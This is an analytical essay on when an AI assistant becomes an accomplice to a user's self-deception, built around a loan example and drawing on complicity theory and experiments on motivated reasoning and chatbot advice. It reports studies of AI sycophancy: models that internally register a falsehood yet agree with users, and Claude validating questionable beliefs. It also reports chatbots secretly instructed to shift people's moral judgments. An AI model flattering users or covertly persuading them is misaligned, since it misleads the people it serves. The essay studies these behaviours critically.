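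The card puzzle holds up fairly well against the objection that different starting beliefs explain the results, because chance decided whether the rule threatened a particular student, and few students can have had firm views about temperament and death among monks. But Dawson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did better on such puzzles when they merely suspected that the rule was false, and students may have doubted a rule that threatened people like themselves because they felt healthy. The hidden-payoff game holds up better. Different starting beliefs can explain why two people weigh a fact differently, but not why someone who cares about the answer turns it down when it is free. The objection doesn't apply to the die experiment either, since its participants had no doubt about which roll came first. However, these last two experiments show people avoiding information and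 making excuses. The evidence that a wish changes how people *weigh* facts in front of them is weaker than the fame of the early studies suggests.

### What weakens the effects

Clear, repeated feedback helps. In the 2015 answer-key study, people who had used the key overpredicted their scores by 1.34 points on the second test, 0.66 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth, where the gap was no longer statistically significant. In a second study, with 148 people, the researchers handed out another key at the third test, and the overprediction returned on the fourth. Given the failed replications, the exact figures may be unreliable. But the overprediction took more than one round of feedback to fade, even though feedback on a quiz is about as clear as feedback gets.

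Sam will rarely get feedback this definite. If the sister goes quiet for a week, she may be angry or just busy. An assistant could make the feedback clearer by asking what she said when she found out about the holiday, or make it less clear by offering three other explanations for her silence.

Removing the excuse also weakened the effect in the die experiment, where people who saw one roll lied less than people who saw three. Showing people the other person's interests helped too, since most shared the money when they could see what the stranger would get, but fewer did when they had to click to find out. An assistant that brings up the sister's position before Sam asks makes her interests visible in the same way, while one that lists ten reasons for delay gives him more excuses, as the extra rolls did.

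Wanting to be right is not always enough. Kunda reports that people who are motivated to be accurate put in more effort, attend more carefully to relevant information and often use more complex rules. Yet Dawson and colleagues note that offering money for a correct solution does little to improve performance on the card puzzle. People who try harder can still overlook the card that matters. Similarly, Sam may sincerely ask an assistant for the truth but never think to mention the promise to pay the sister back. The assistant might learn of the promise by asking what the two of them agreed.

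The role of accountability is less clear. Kunda's review found that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to others, and a private chat removes that expectation. But it presumably matters who the others are. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people can keep up a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. Sam has much more reason to check the story before explaining the loan to the sister than before explaining it to an assistant that has already agreed.

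## When an assistant becomes an accomplice

An assistant should count as an accomplice only when the conversation itself gave it grounds for a different answer. This definition is more useful than Wehofsits's broad use of the word, which would include even an assistant that Sam had fooled completely. It isn't enough that the assistant agreed with Sam, who might be right, or even that it contributed to a false belief, since Sam might have left out the holiday and given it no reason to doubt the story. Philosophers who write about complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, have already worked out most of what this definition needs.

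### What complicity requires

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) is the most detailed modern treatment of complicity. *Epistemic Complicity* (Boult, 2024) retells one of its cases, in which a man gets sleeping pills from his doctor to keep his husband asleep while he goes out with a lover. If the doctor is the lover, the two men share a plan. If the doctor disapproves of the affair but prescribes the pills anyway, because he wants data for a study or just the fee, he still seems complicit. He doesn't seem complicit if he thinks the pills are for the man himself and nobody could reasonably expect him to know better.

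Boult draws on Lepora and Goodin for three minimum conditions for complicity. The helper must contribute causally to the wrong or harm, and not by accident; must know about the contribution, or be culpably ignorant of it; and must know that what they contribute to is wrong or harmful, or be culpably ignorant of that. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from joint wrongdoing, in which each person is a full wrongdoer, and from involvement with no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past.

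The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks an accomplice must also intend to do their part in a collective act with a shared goal. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, where no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm but every crew seems implicated in it. On this view an assistant could hardly ever be Sam's accomplice, because it would have to share with Sam the goal of fooling Sam, and if Mele is right about self-deception, Sam doesn't have that goal. Lepora and Goodin's account suits the case better because it doesn't require a shared goal.

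The assistant's answer can contribute to Sam's self-deception even if Sam would have found an excuse anyway. Boult discusses a motion that needs three votes and gets four. It would still have passed if any one of them had been missing, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote contributed, since each was a necessary part of some set of three votes that was enough. Similarly, if three agreeable answers would convince Sam and Sam collects four in separate conversations, all four contributed.

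A harder question is whether Sam does anything wrong by believing something. Boult argues that people can be complicit in "epistemic" wrongs and harms, such as careless inquiry or beliefs that a person is to blame for holding without good reason. He imagines Carl, a newscaster who writes divisive monologues for the ratings but doesn't believe them. Carl may reason carefully, yet he shares the blame for his audience's bad reasoning. An assistant that gives Sam a list of accurate but misleading excuses could be in a similar position. Unlike the man with the sleeping pills, however, Sam is one of the victims, along with the sister, who doesn't get her money.

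### The definition

An assistant plays the accomplice role in a user's self-deception when three conditions hold:

1. **Contribution:** its answer helps the user adopt or keep the false belief.
2. **Signs:** the assistant had signs that this was happening.
3. **No offset:** the assistant did nothing to counter the effect.

An assistant can offset the effect without refusing the request. If it gives Sam reasons for repaying later and also mentions that the sister lent the money for a car repair, Sam can weigh the reasons against that fact. A stock line such as "every family is different" wouldn't help, because it fits any belief Sam might hold.

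The conditions determine whether an assistant plays the role, but not how bad that is. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, gives a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how voluntarily the helper acted and what the helper knew. Badness refers to the principal's wrong. If an assistant shares no purpose with the user, the second term is zero, leaving the product of responsibility, badness and contribution. Suppose responsibility is 0.5 in two cases. An assistant that does most of the persuading when Sam talks himself into the loan might score 0.9 for contribution and 0.2 for badness, giving 0.09. An assistant that slightly encourages someone to believe their chest pains are only stress might score 0.3 for contribution and 0.9 for badness,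 giving 0.135. These invented numbers illustrate how a small contribution to a dangerous belief can be worse than a large contribution to a fairly harmless one.

The formula also separates complicity from blame. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery, but has no responsibility in the formula's sense and so deserves no blame. An assistant might also be complicit but blameless, if it isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible. Mellema (2016) disagrees in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holding that an accomplice's contributing action is always blameworthy. On his view, calling an assistant an accomplice would mean blaming it, which seems a good reason not to adopt his view here.

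### Signs instead of knowledge

Lepora and Goodin's conditions refer to what the helper knows, and whether an assistant knows anything is controversial. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses one view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On that view, experiments could partly settle whether an assistant believed that Sam was fooling himself.

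*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, in twelve models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. A small set of heads carried a signal that a statement was false, both when a model judged the statement on its own and when a user pressed the model to agree with it. Switching off these heads in one small model raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway, but does not claim that they intend to lie or are aware of doing so.

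Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, describe two mechanisms in three fairly small models. When a user states a wrong opinion, the opinion biases which answer the model retrieves, so the model doesn't seem to be withholding a right answer it has ready. But when the user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of attention heads suppresses the correct answer that the model has already given.

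Both papers mainly concern factual questions with a correct answer, but nobody can look up whether Sam's sister is overreacting. Pandey also tested agreement on contested opinions and found that this agreement used many of the same attention heads but a different internal signal. So even if a model has an internal signal that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia, it may have no comparable signal when it takes Sam's side against the sister.

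The law often avoids this kind of problem by asking what someone should have known. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes Gabriel Hallevy's classification of offenses into those that require knowledge, those that require only that a reasonable person would have known, and those that require no particular mental state. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) recommends objective standards for AI because current systems don't have intentions the way people do. The law firm Jones Walker describes a related argument by Gervais and Nay, who point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

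The condition about signs can follow the same approach and require that the conversation contained signs of self-deception that a careful human reader would have noticed. Anyone with the transcript can check this without determining what the assistant knew. The condition also leaves open who is to blame. Ayres and Balkin note in a shorter version of their argument that the programs are not the responsible actors. If anyone deserves blame for an assistant that routinely ignores such signs, it is probably the developer.

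One sign of motivated reasoning is that the user mentions a fact that counts against the belief they want and asks for help getting around it. Sam might write, "Technically she said it was for the car, but she never asked for receipts." Another sign is that the user gets an unwelcome answer and asks again, leaving out the fact that led to it. Wanting reassurance is not a useful sign, because nearly everyone who describes a quarrel wants some.

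This version has a loophole, because a developer could train an assistant never to ask questions so that fewer signs would appear. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) mentions the legal idea of willful blindness, where people avoid finding something out because knowing it could get them into more trouble. An obvious gap in the story should therefore count as a sign, which would close part of the loophole. If Sam writes that the sister is furious about how the money was spent but doesn't say how it was spent, a careful reader would want to know.

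### Sycophancy, tools and advocates

Sycophancy is a tendency an assistant shows over many conversations, whereas the accomplice role depends on what both parties do in one conversation. Either can occur without the other. An assistant that overpraises a beginner's first poem is sycophantic, but a beginner who has no reason to doubt the praise has been misled and is not self-deceived. An assistant with no general tendency to flatter could still become an accomplice by giving Sam an accurate list of families who forgave loans and ignoring the remark about the car.

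Researchers can measure sycophancy with questions that have known answers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses simple arithmetic. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 6 counts as genuine agreement, while agreeing with one who says it is 5 counts as sycophancy. It is harder to measure whether an assistant is an accomplice to self-deception, because that depends on what the user wants and what other evidence they have.

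A tool can also help people deceive themselves. Someone who weighs himself only after skipping dinner gets a flattering number from an accurate scale. But the scale has no information about the skipped dinner, so it doesn't meet the condition about signs. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), current law also treats AI systems as property, a "mere instrument". That may be right as a matter of law, but an assistant's input, unlike a scale's, can include the user's whole story. The assistant is working as a tool if Sam asks only what 4,000 dollars comes to in twelve monthly payments, but not if Sam adds two paragraphs about the sister and asks for a verdict.

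An advocate such as Nickerson's defense lawyer usually doesn't mislead the judge, who knows whom the lawyer represents and also hears the other side. But when Sam asks an assistant for the best case for delay, Sam is both the client and the judge, and nobody argues for the sister. If Sam replies "So I'm in the right, then", that is a sign that Sam has mistaken a one-sided argument for an impartial judgment.

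### How far users take part

Many users take an active part when an assistant flatters them. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) draws on Simone Natale's argument that people who use digital media help to deceive themselves. Chatbot users, for example, fill in gaps with the social expectations they would have of a person. Narwane and colleagues suggest that both the user and the AI may be accomplices in deceptive design. They recognize that this may sound harsh toward users, but think it could be good news because people who take part in a deception can also stop.

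The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and their collaborators used automated classifiers to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to less accurate beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. They rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

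Severe cases were rare. According to a summary by Anthropic, severe distortion of beliefs occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and of actions in about 1 in 6,000. But a severe distortion of belief meant something like confirming a delusion or making up information. Sam's case is closer to the moderate level, found in about 1 in 245 conversations, where Claude validated a questionable belief, failed to challenge a misperception or gave biased information. At least one moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper, or about 9.5% according to a chart in Anthropic's summary, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

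When Claude put users' beliefs at risk, it mostly did so by validating what they already thought, and rarely by outright fabrication. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, as in Sam's question about the sister. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and rarely tested the belief against reality. In the conversations about value judgments, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few pushed back on the answer. Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" and that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

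Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it moves some of the responsibility from its product to its customers. The pattern in the data is still plausible, but it doesn't excuse the assistant. In complicity cases the principal usually takes an active part. The man with the sleeping pills asked the doctor for them, and that doesn't excuse the doctor. Asking for a comforting answer also isn't consent to be deceived, because someone who doesn't realize that a belief is false can't knowingly agree to be misled about it.

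User ratings also support this. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret ("it wasn't me"), but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. If the deception had worked, we would expect this, because people who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about it. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor disempowering answers. On 360 prompts written to invite such answers, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses didn't much change how often the answers were disempowering.

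The study doesn't measure self-deception. Its classifiers didn't establish whether users wanted the beliefs or had evidence against them, and some of the severe cases, such as elaborate stories of surveillance, may involve illness. The classifiers were also imprecise. Their ratings were within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

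Some of the conversations may instead show belief offloading, in which people hand over the work of forming a belief to an AI system. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes three stages. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of the system's output, then reasons or acts on it, and finally keeps it as part of how they see things. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks where to buy groceries, follows a suggestion to try the upmarket chain Waitrose, keeps shopping there, and gradually comes to identify with its "posh" customers.

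The newcomer's case is not self-deception, because it doesn't require a wish to be posh. But offloading and self-deception can occur together. Sam might adopt an assistant's phrase "family contribution" for the 4,000 dollars, skip a payment because of it, and still be using the phrase at Christmas. This is offloading if Sam would have accepted any description the assistant offered. If Sam would have rejected "unpaid debt" and kept asking, then the wish not to owe the money partly explains why Sam adopted the phrase.

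### Hard cases

A student asks for the strongest case against a policy she supports because her debate team has drawn that side. The answer will be one-sided, but the assistant isn't an accomplice, because she knows it is an exercise and has no wish to believe it. However, a request labeled "debate practice" may be something else. If the motion is that a person who borrows 4,000 dollars from a sister for a car and spends half of it on a holiday need not hurry to repay it, a careful reader may suspect that the user is trying to justify not repaying a real loan.

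**A lawyer's brief.** Helping a lawyer write a brief is ordinary advocacy. But suppose a user who is representing himself gets a persuasive brief from the assistant, then asks whether to turn down a settlement because his case is so strong. The assistant deliberately left the weaknesses out of the brief, and his question shows that he has forgotten this or wants to forget it. If his case is weak, an assistant that answered from the brief alone would meet all three conditions.

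**Reframing a failure.** A woman who has failed a professional exam writes that she is stupid and will never amount to anything. An assistant might point out that one exam can't show this and that she can take it again. It would not be an accomplice, because this kinder belief is also better supported. But if she had mentioned that she didn't study and the assistant told her the exam was unfair, it would be an accomplice. A practical test is whether the account still comforts her when it includes the awkward fact. The assistant could pass this test by saying, "You didn't study this time, so this result doesn't tell you much about your ability."

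Some comforting beliefs fail this test and do good anyway. Someone who slightly overrates her chances on a retake may be more willing to sign up for it. The definition still applies if her belief is false and the signs are there, which may seem too strict. But Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be right on balance, though it still needs a justification. An assistant can easily justify leaving a little optimism unchallenged before a retake.

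A woman writes that her husband checks her phone, has taken her bank card and says she is overreacting. She asks whether she is. Sam asks nearly the same question about the sister, and a detector that looked only for requests for validation would treat the two alike. But what the woman reports is evidence that she isn't overreacting, while Sam's account includes facts that count against the answer Sam wants. Telling her that her worry is reasonable therefore doesn't help her deceive herself. If she is deceiving herself, it may be by hoping that things aren't so bad, and an assistant that tried to be even-handed by suggesting innocent reasons for taking the card could help her do that.

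This case also makes the figures from Claude harder to interpret. In some of Sharma and colleagues' examples of distorted value judgments, Claude confidently labeled users' partners "abusive" or "manipulative" and told users to leave. Nobody outside those relationships can say how many of the labels were correct. In a separate group of conversations in the same study, users disclosed domestic violence, including strangulation. The researchers say that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before concerns about empowerment.

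### What a suspicion is worth

Even a good detector of self-deception would often flag people wrongly, because most people who want to justify a choice may have good reasons for it. Suppose 20 of every 100 such requests are self-deceptive, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would flag 16 requests of each kind, so half of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
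|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deceptive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not self-deceptive | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Half of the flagged users are not deceiving themselves. If only 5 of the 100 requests were self-deceptive, the same detector would flag 4 users correctly and 19 wrongly, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct. With 20 self-deceptive requests, 90% of its flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 2% of the other users. These rates are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

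Making assistants less agreeable in general doesn't avoid the problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which adjusting a model's internal workings to reduce sycophancy also made it less likely to agree with users who were right.

Whether an assistant should act on a flag depends on how much its response would help a user who is deceiving themselves and how much it would harm one who isn't. When half of the flags are right, acting on them does more good than harm overall only if the benefit to the first user is greater than the harm to the second. When 17% are right, the benefit has to be nearly five times the harm. Since an assistant rarely knows which situation it is in, a good response must do little harm when the suspicion is mistaken. If Sam has lost a job and fully intends to repay the money, a question about what the sister expected takes a few seconds to answer, while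 an accusation of making excuses would insult someone who had done nothing wrong.

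## Asking for reasons to do what one already wants to do

Cushman's rationalizers find their reasons after they act, but Sam hasn't yet decided when to repay the sister. Finding a reason at this stage is more like getting permission, so the reasons Sam asks for in request (a) could affect what Sam does as well as how Sam feels about it.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe rationalization as a search for justification that is biased by whatever makes the conclusion attractive, such as self-interest. In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) separates factors that people think they should consider from those they want to consider but know they shouldn't. A man who dreads what a medical check-up might find knows that dread is a poor reason to skip it. Being too busy is a better reason, and because he decides how busy is too busy, his dread can influence that decision without his mentioning it.

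Someone who already wants to do something needs only one reason they can accept. *Thinking before sinning*, a review of research on why people give in to temptation, argues that indulgence sometimes depends less on self-control than on whether people have a justification. Justifications that have worked in experiments include having made an effort, achieved something, helped someone or held back earlier. In the studies in *Justification and Indulgence*, people did real work and made real choices between treats and necessities, such as gourmet chocolates and batteries. Justifications mattered more to people who felt guiltier about indulging. An excuse may therefore most influence people with real misgivings.

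### Searching for one good excuse

Suppose a woman wants to quit her job with no other job lined up, and will do it as soon as she finds one reason that convinces her. If, for illustration, each reason she thinks of has a 10% chance of convincing her, and she gives up after five, the chance that she finds one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If an assistant gives her five reasons that each have a 60% chance, it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Her standards are the same in both cases, but she is more likely to quit with the assistant's help because it gives her better excuses.

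As with Sam's five fresh conversations, the tries wouldn't be fully independent. If the assistant gave the same reason every time, her chance would stay at 60% however often she asked, so in real use it is probably between 60% and 99%. Rephrasing the question is more likely to produce new reasons than regenerating the answer to the same wording, which may produce much the same ones.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied conversations between 266 people and chatbots about 50 controversial topics. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' positions moved more, narrowing the gap between them. Exchanges in which people told personal stories were the most likely to change either side's position. Someone who keeps explaining why this job is different may eventually get the answer she wants without starting again or consciously looking for it.

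A convincing reason to quit is weak evidence that quitting is wise if it took several tries to find. Suppose each try produces a convincing reason 60% of the time if quitting is wise and 30% of the time if it isn't. A convincing reason on the first try doubles the odds that quitting is wise. But four failures followed by a success would happen about 1.5% of the time if quitting is wise (0.4⁴ × 0.6) and 7.2% of the time if it isn't (0.7⁴ × 0.3), so the five tries together count almost five to one against quitting. Someone who forgets the four failures will count the fifth answer as two to one in favor.

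Some evidence suggests that people don't just look for the answer they want. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots gave advice on each. The first recommended the option that the person's values favored and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values to the opposite option. When asked which chatbot they would consult, participants chose the third most often, 40% of the time.

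However, the dilemmas weren't the participants' own, so they had nothing to gain from either answer. The researchers also used a questionnaire about values to infer which option people favored. When participants later considered using the chatbots for new tasks, including ones where the chatbot would act for them, their preferences shifted toward the chatbot that agreed with them on both counts. People may enjoy an unexpected view of an invented dilemma but be less open to one about their own check-up.

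It is also unclear how good an excuse has to be. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on a moral dilemma influenced people about equally whether or not it came with an argument. The paper suggests that people welcome advice because it relieves them of a difficult choice, and find a justification for following it afterward. If so, "put yourself first" might help the woman quit as much as a page of arguments would. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice from an AI. Both results could be right if a bad argument is worse than none. People can notice the flaws in a bad argument, but they can supply their own reasons when advice comes without one.

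### Real choices after a chat

The findings above don't show that the reasons an assistant supplies change what people do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, across an unusually wide range of choices. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. Real money was involved in 24 of the 30. In one of these, people decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the experimenters would double it but that there was a 10% chance it would be lost. In others, they divided money between savings and an investment fund, or chose how many counting tasks to do for 25 cents each. The other six tasks were hypothetical, such as naming a price for two bags of coffee.

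Participants first said which way they were leaning. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat or to talk for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 in some conversations and GPT-4o in others. The baseline chatbot imitated ordinary ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Overall, 62% of the considerations raised by the baseline chatbot supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

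If flattering advice pushes people further in the direction they already favor, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Without a chat, their average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices on each task vary. The baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, about a fifth, with both groups moving roughly the same distance. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

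The estimates pointed toward a narrower gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and moral tasks followed the same pattern. Only the coffee purchase, the task closest to ordinary shopping, leaned noticeably the other way, but with 30 tasks, one such result could easily be chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap mainly by giving people information. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to it. Choices also moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations. Users may discount the amount of flattery they are used to, but not any flattery beyond that. This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot had no overall effect, and why the baseline one had less effect on people who used AI less than weekly. These explanations rest mostly on correlations. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly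 less useful and less enjoyable.

This is good news about ordinary advice, but it applies less clearly to someone looking for an excuse. A participant who leans toward saving her 2 dollars isn't necessarily tempted by anything, and the suggested opening message described the task and her leaning without asking for reasons on one side. The more sycophantic chatbot is closer to what Sam asked for. On average, people who talked to it ended up about where they would have been on their own, so they missed the correction an ordinary conversation would have given them.

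### A lottery prize and a nepotistic manager

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a clearer temptation. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers. Average gifts were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

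The AI affirmed what participants were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference to the model accommodating the user's perspective. Participants mostly kept to their plans. Among those who received advice, the amount they named before the chat accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

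The evidence that AI advice made no difference to donations is weak, however. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to about £1 more than people gave without advice. A £10 drop would mean that talking to the AI had reduced donations by a third.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, did find a change. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half the conversations, the chatbot secretly tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. In the others, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

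Forty-seven people answered again two weeks after the conversation. Their ratings that the chatbot tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 right after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Twenty-six of them also had low ratings that it tried to raise, and these averaged 3.2, 4.4 and 4.7 at the same three points. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it was trying to persuade them.

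Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme when people answer again. To check this, Teng and colleagues looked at neutral conversations with similar starting ratings. Those ratings did not change significantly right after the conversation, so the immediate effect looks real. But high ratings in the neutral condition also fell over the next two weeks, so some of the apparently lasting shift toward leniency might have happened without any persuasion.

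### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the experiments measured. Conlon and Schwardmann tracked people who leaned in opposite directions, and Teng and colleagues tracked whether each person moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. The donation experiment mainly compared group averages, which could stay the same if the AI made generous people give less and selfish people give more.

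The donation experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 140 people making decisions in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about £8 or more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot moved each group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be less than £3 in the donation experiment. Teng's sample was much smaller than the donation experiment's, and small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

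Teng's chatbot was also told to push people in one direction, while the one in the donation experiment was told only to discuss the decision. An AI that tries to persuade people can change how much they give. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Advice can also push people in the selfish direction. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI, much as spare die rolls gave people an excuse to lie.

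Someone who asks an assistant for reasons to quit their job is in effect instructing it to persuade them. Experiments in which the chatbot only discusses a decision may therefore understate the effect of asking for a one-sided case.

The other large difference is between judging and acting. You can think better of a nepotistic manager without giving anything up, but if you choose to give £10 more to charity, you lose that £10 if you win. Even in Teng's study, people who became more lenient about an act did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought it deserved. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) directly compared effects on attitudes and actions, using real petitions and donations with 14,779 people. Talking to a persuasive AI raised petition signing by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in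 the other. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, but there were only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship between attitude change and signing.

In exploratory analyses in the same paper, attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while behavior changed mainly among people who already did. This pattern may not carry over to private decisions such as leaving a job, which is much harder than signing a petition. If it does, the people most likely to act on an assistant's reasons are those who already wanted to act, and they are also the people who ask for such reasons.

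Evidence from everyday life is consistent with the idea that people ask AI for reasons to do what they already want to do, but can't establish it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with about 60% of a control group who had talked about hobbies. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice. An overall measure of sycophancy didn't predict who followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, flattery did. These figures are self-reported, and nobody knows how many people would have done the same thing without the advice.

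An assistant can also help someone deceive themselves without changing what they do. The man who dreads his check-up might have skipped it without an assistant's help, but he would probably have felt uneasy, and that might have led him to book another. If an assistant convinces him that he is too busy and too healthy to need one, he still skips it but thinks he made a sensible decision. A study that recorded only whether he attended would find no effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the baseline chatbot became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, even on tasks with no correct answer. Some of that confidence may have been justified, since the chatbot also gave them useful information, but confidence that comes from a good excuse could feel the same.

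## Asking for evidence on one side only

In request (b), Sam asks an assistant for evidence that families usually treat loans like this one as gifts. Suppose it replies with five true stories of families who did. Sam could confirm every story and still know almost nothing about what families usually do.

### What five true stories are worth

Suppose either gifts are usual, and 60% of families end up treating such a loan as a gift, or they are unusual, and 30% do. Sam starts out thinking these are equally likely. A family picked at random is twice as likely to have treated the loan as a gift if gifts are usual, so finding one that did doubles the odds that they are. Finding five in a row multiplies the odds by 2⁵ = 32, and Sam should then be 32/33, or about 97%, sure that gifts are usual.

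But the assistant didn't pick families at random. It looked for gift stories because Sam asked for them, and there are far more than five online whether the true figure is 60% or 30%. Sam would have received much the same list either way, so it should barely change Sam's estimate of 50%.

Sam needs to know how many families the assistant passed over. The chance that a random family insisted on repayment is 40% if gifts are usual and 70% if they are not, so each such family multiplies the odds that gifts are usual by 4/7. If the assistant found its five stories by looking at only five random families, the odds are 32 to 1, and Sam should be 97% sure that gifts are usual. If it looked at ten, the odds are 32 × (4/7)⁵, or about 2 to 1, and Sam should be 66% sure. If it looked at twenty, Sam should be less than 1% sure.

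A one-sided search can still be informative. If the assistant searched hard for gift stories and found only one, that would be good evidence that gifts are rare. Some facts are also convincing even if Sam went looking for them. If Sam's old messages include one from the sister that reads "keep it, it's a present", that is strong evidence, because she probably wouldn't have written it if she had meant the money as a loan. The test is whether the assistant would have found something just as good if the claim were false.

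Sam is well placed to apply this test, having written the request. It is harder to allow for a selection that nobody intended.

### How the wording of a question selects the answer

Most people don't openly ask for one side, but their wording can have a similar effect. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned to one side. The terms tended to lean toward what people already believed, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

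The researchers then assigned search terms at random, so that some people googled "nuclear energy is good" and others "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterward differed in the direction of the term they had used. The wording alone didn't cause this, since beliefs didn't differ in another group who saw identical, balanced results but thought they came from different caffeine searches. One-sided searches also affected a small real choice. Among 346 Dutch students, 52% of those told to search for caffeine's health benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those told to search for its risks.

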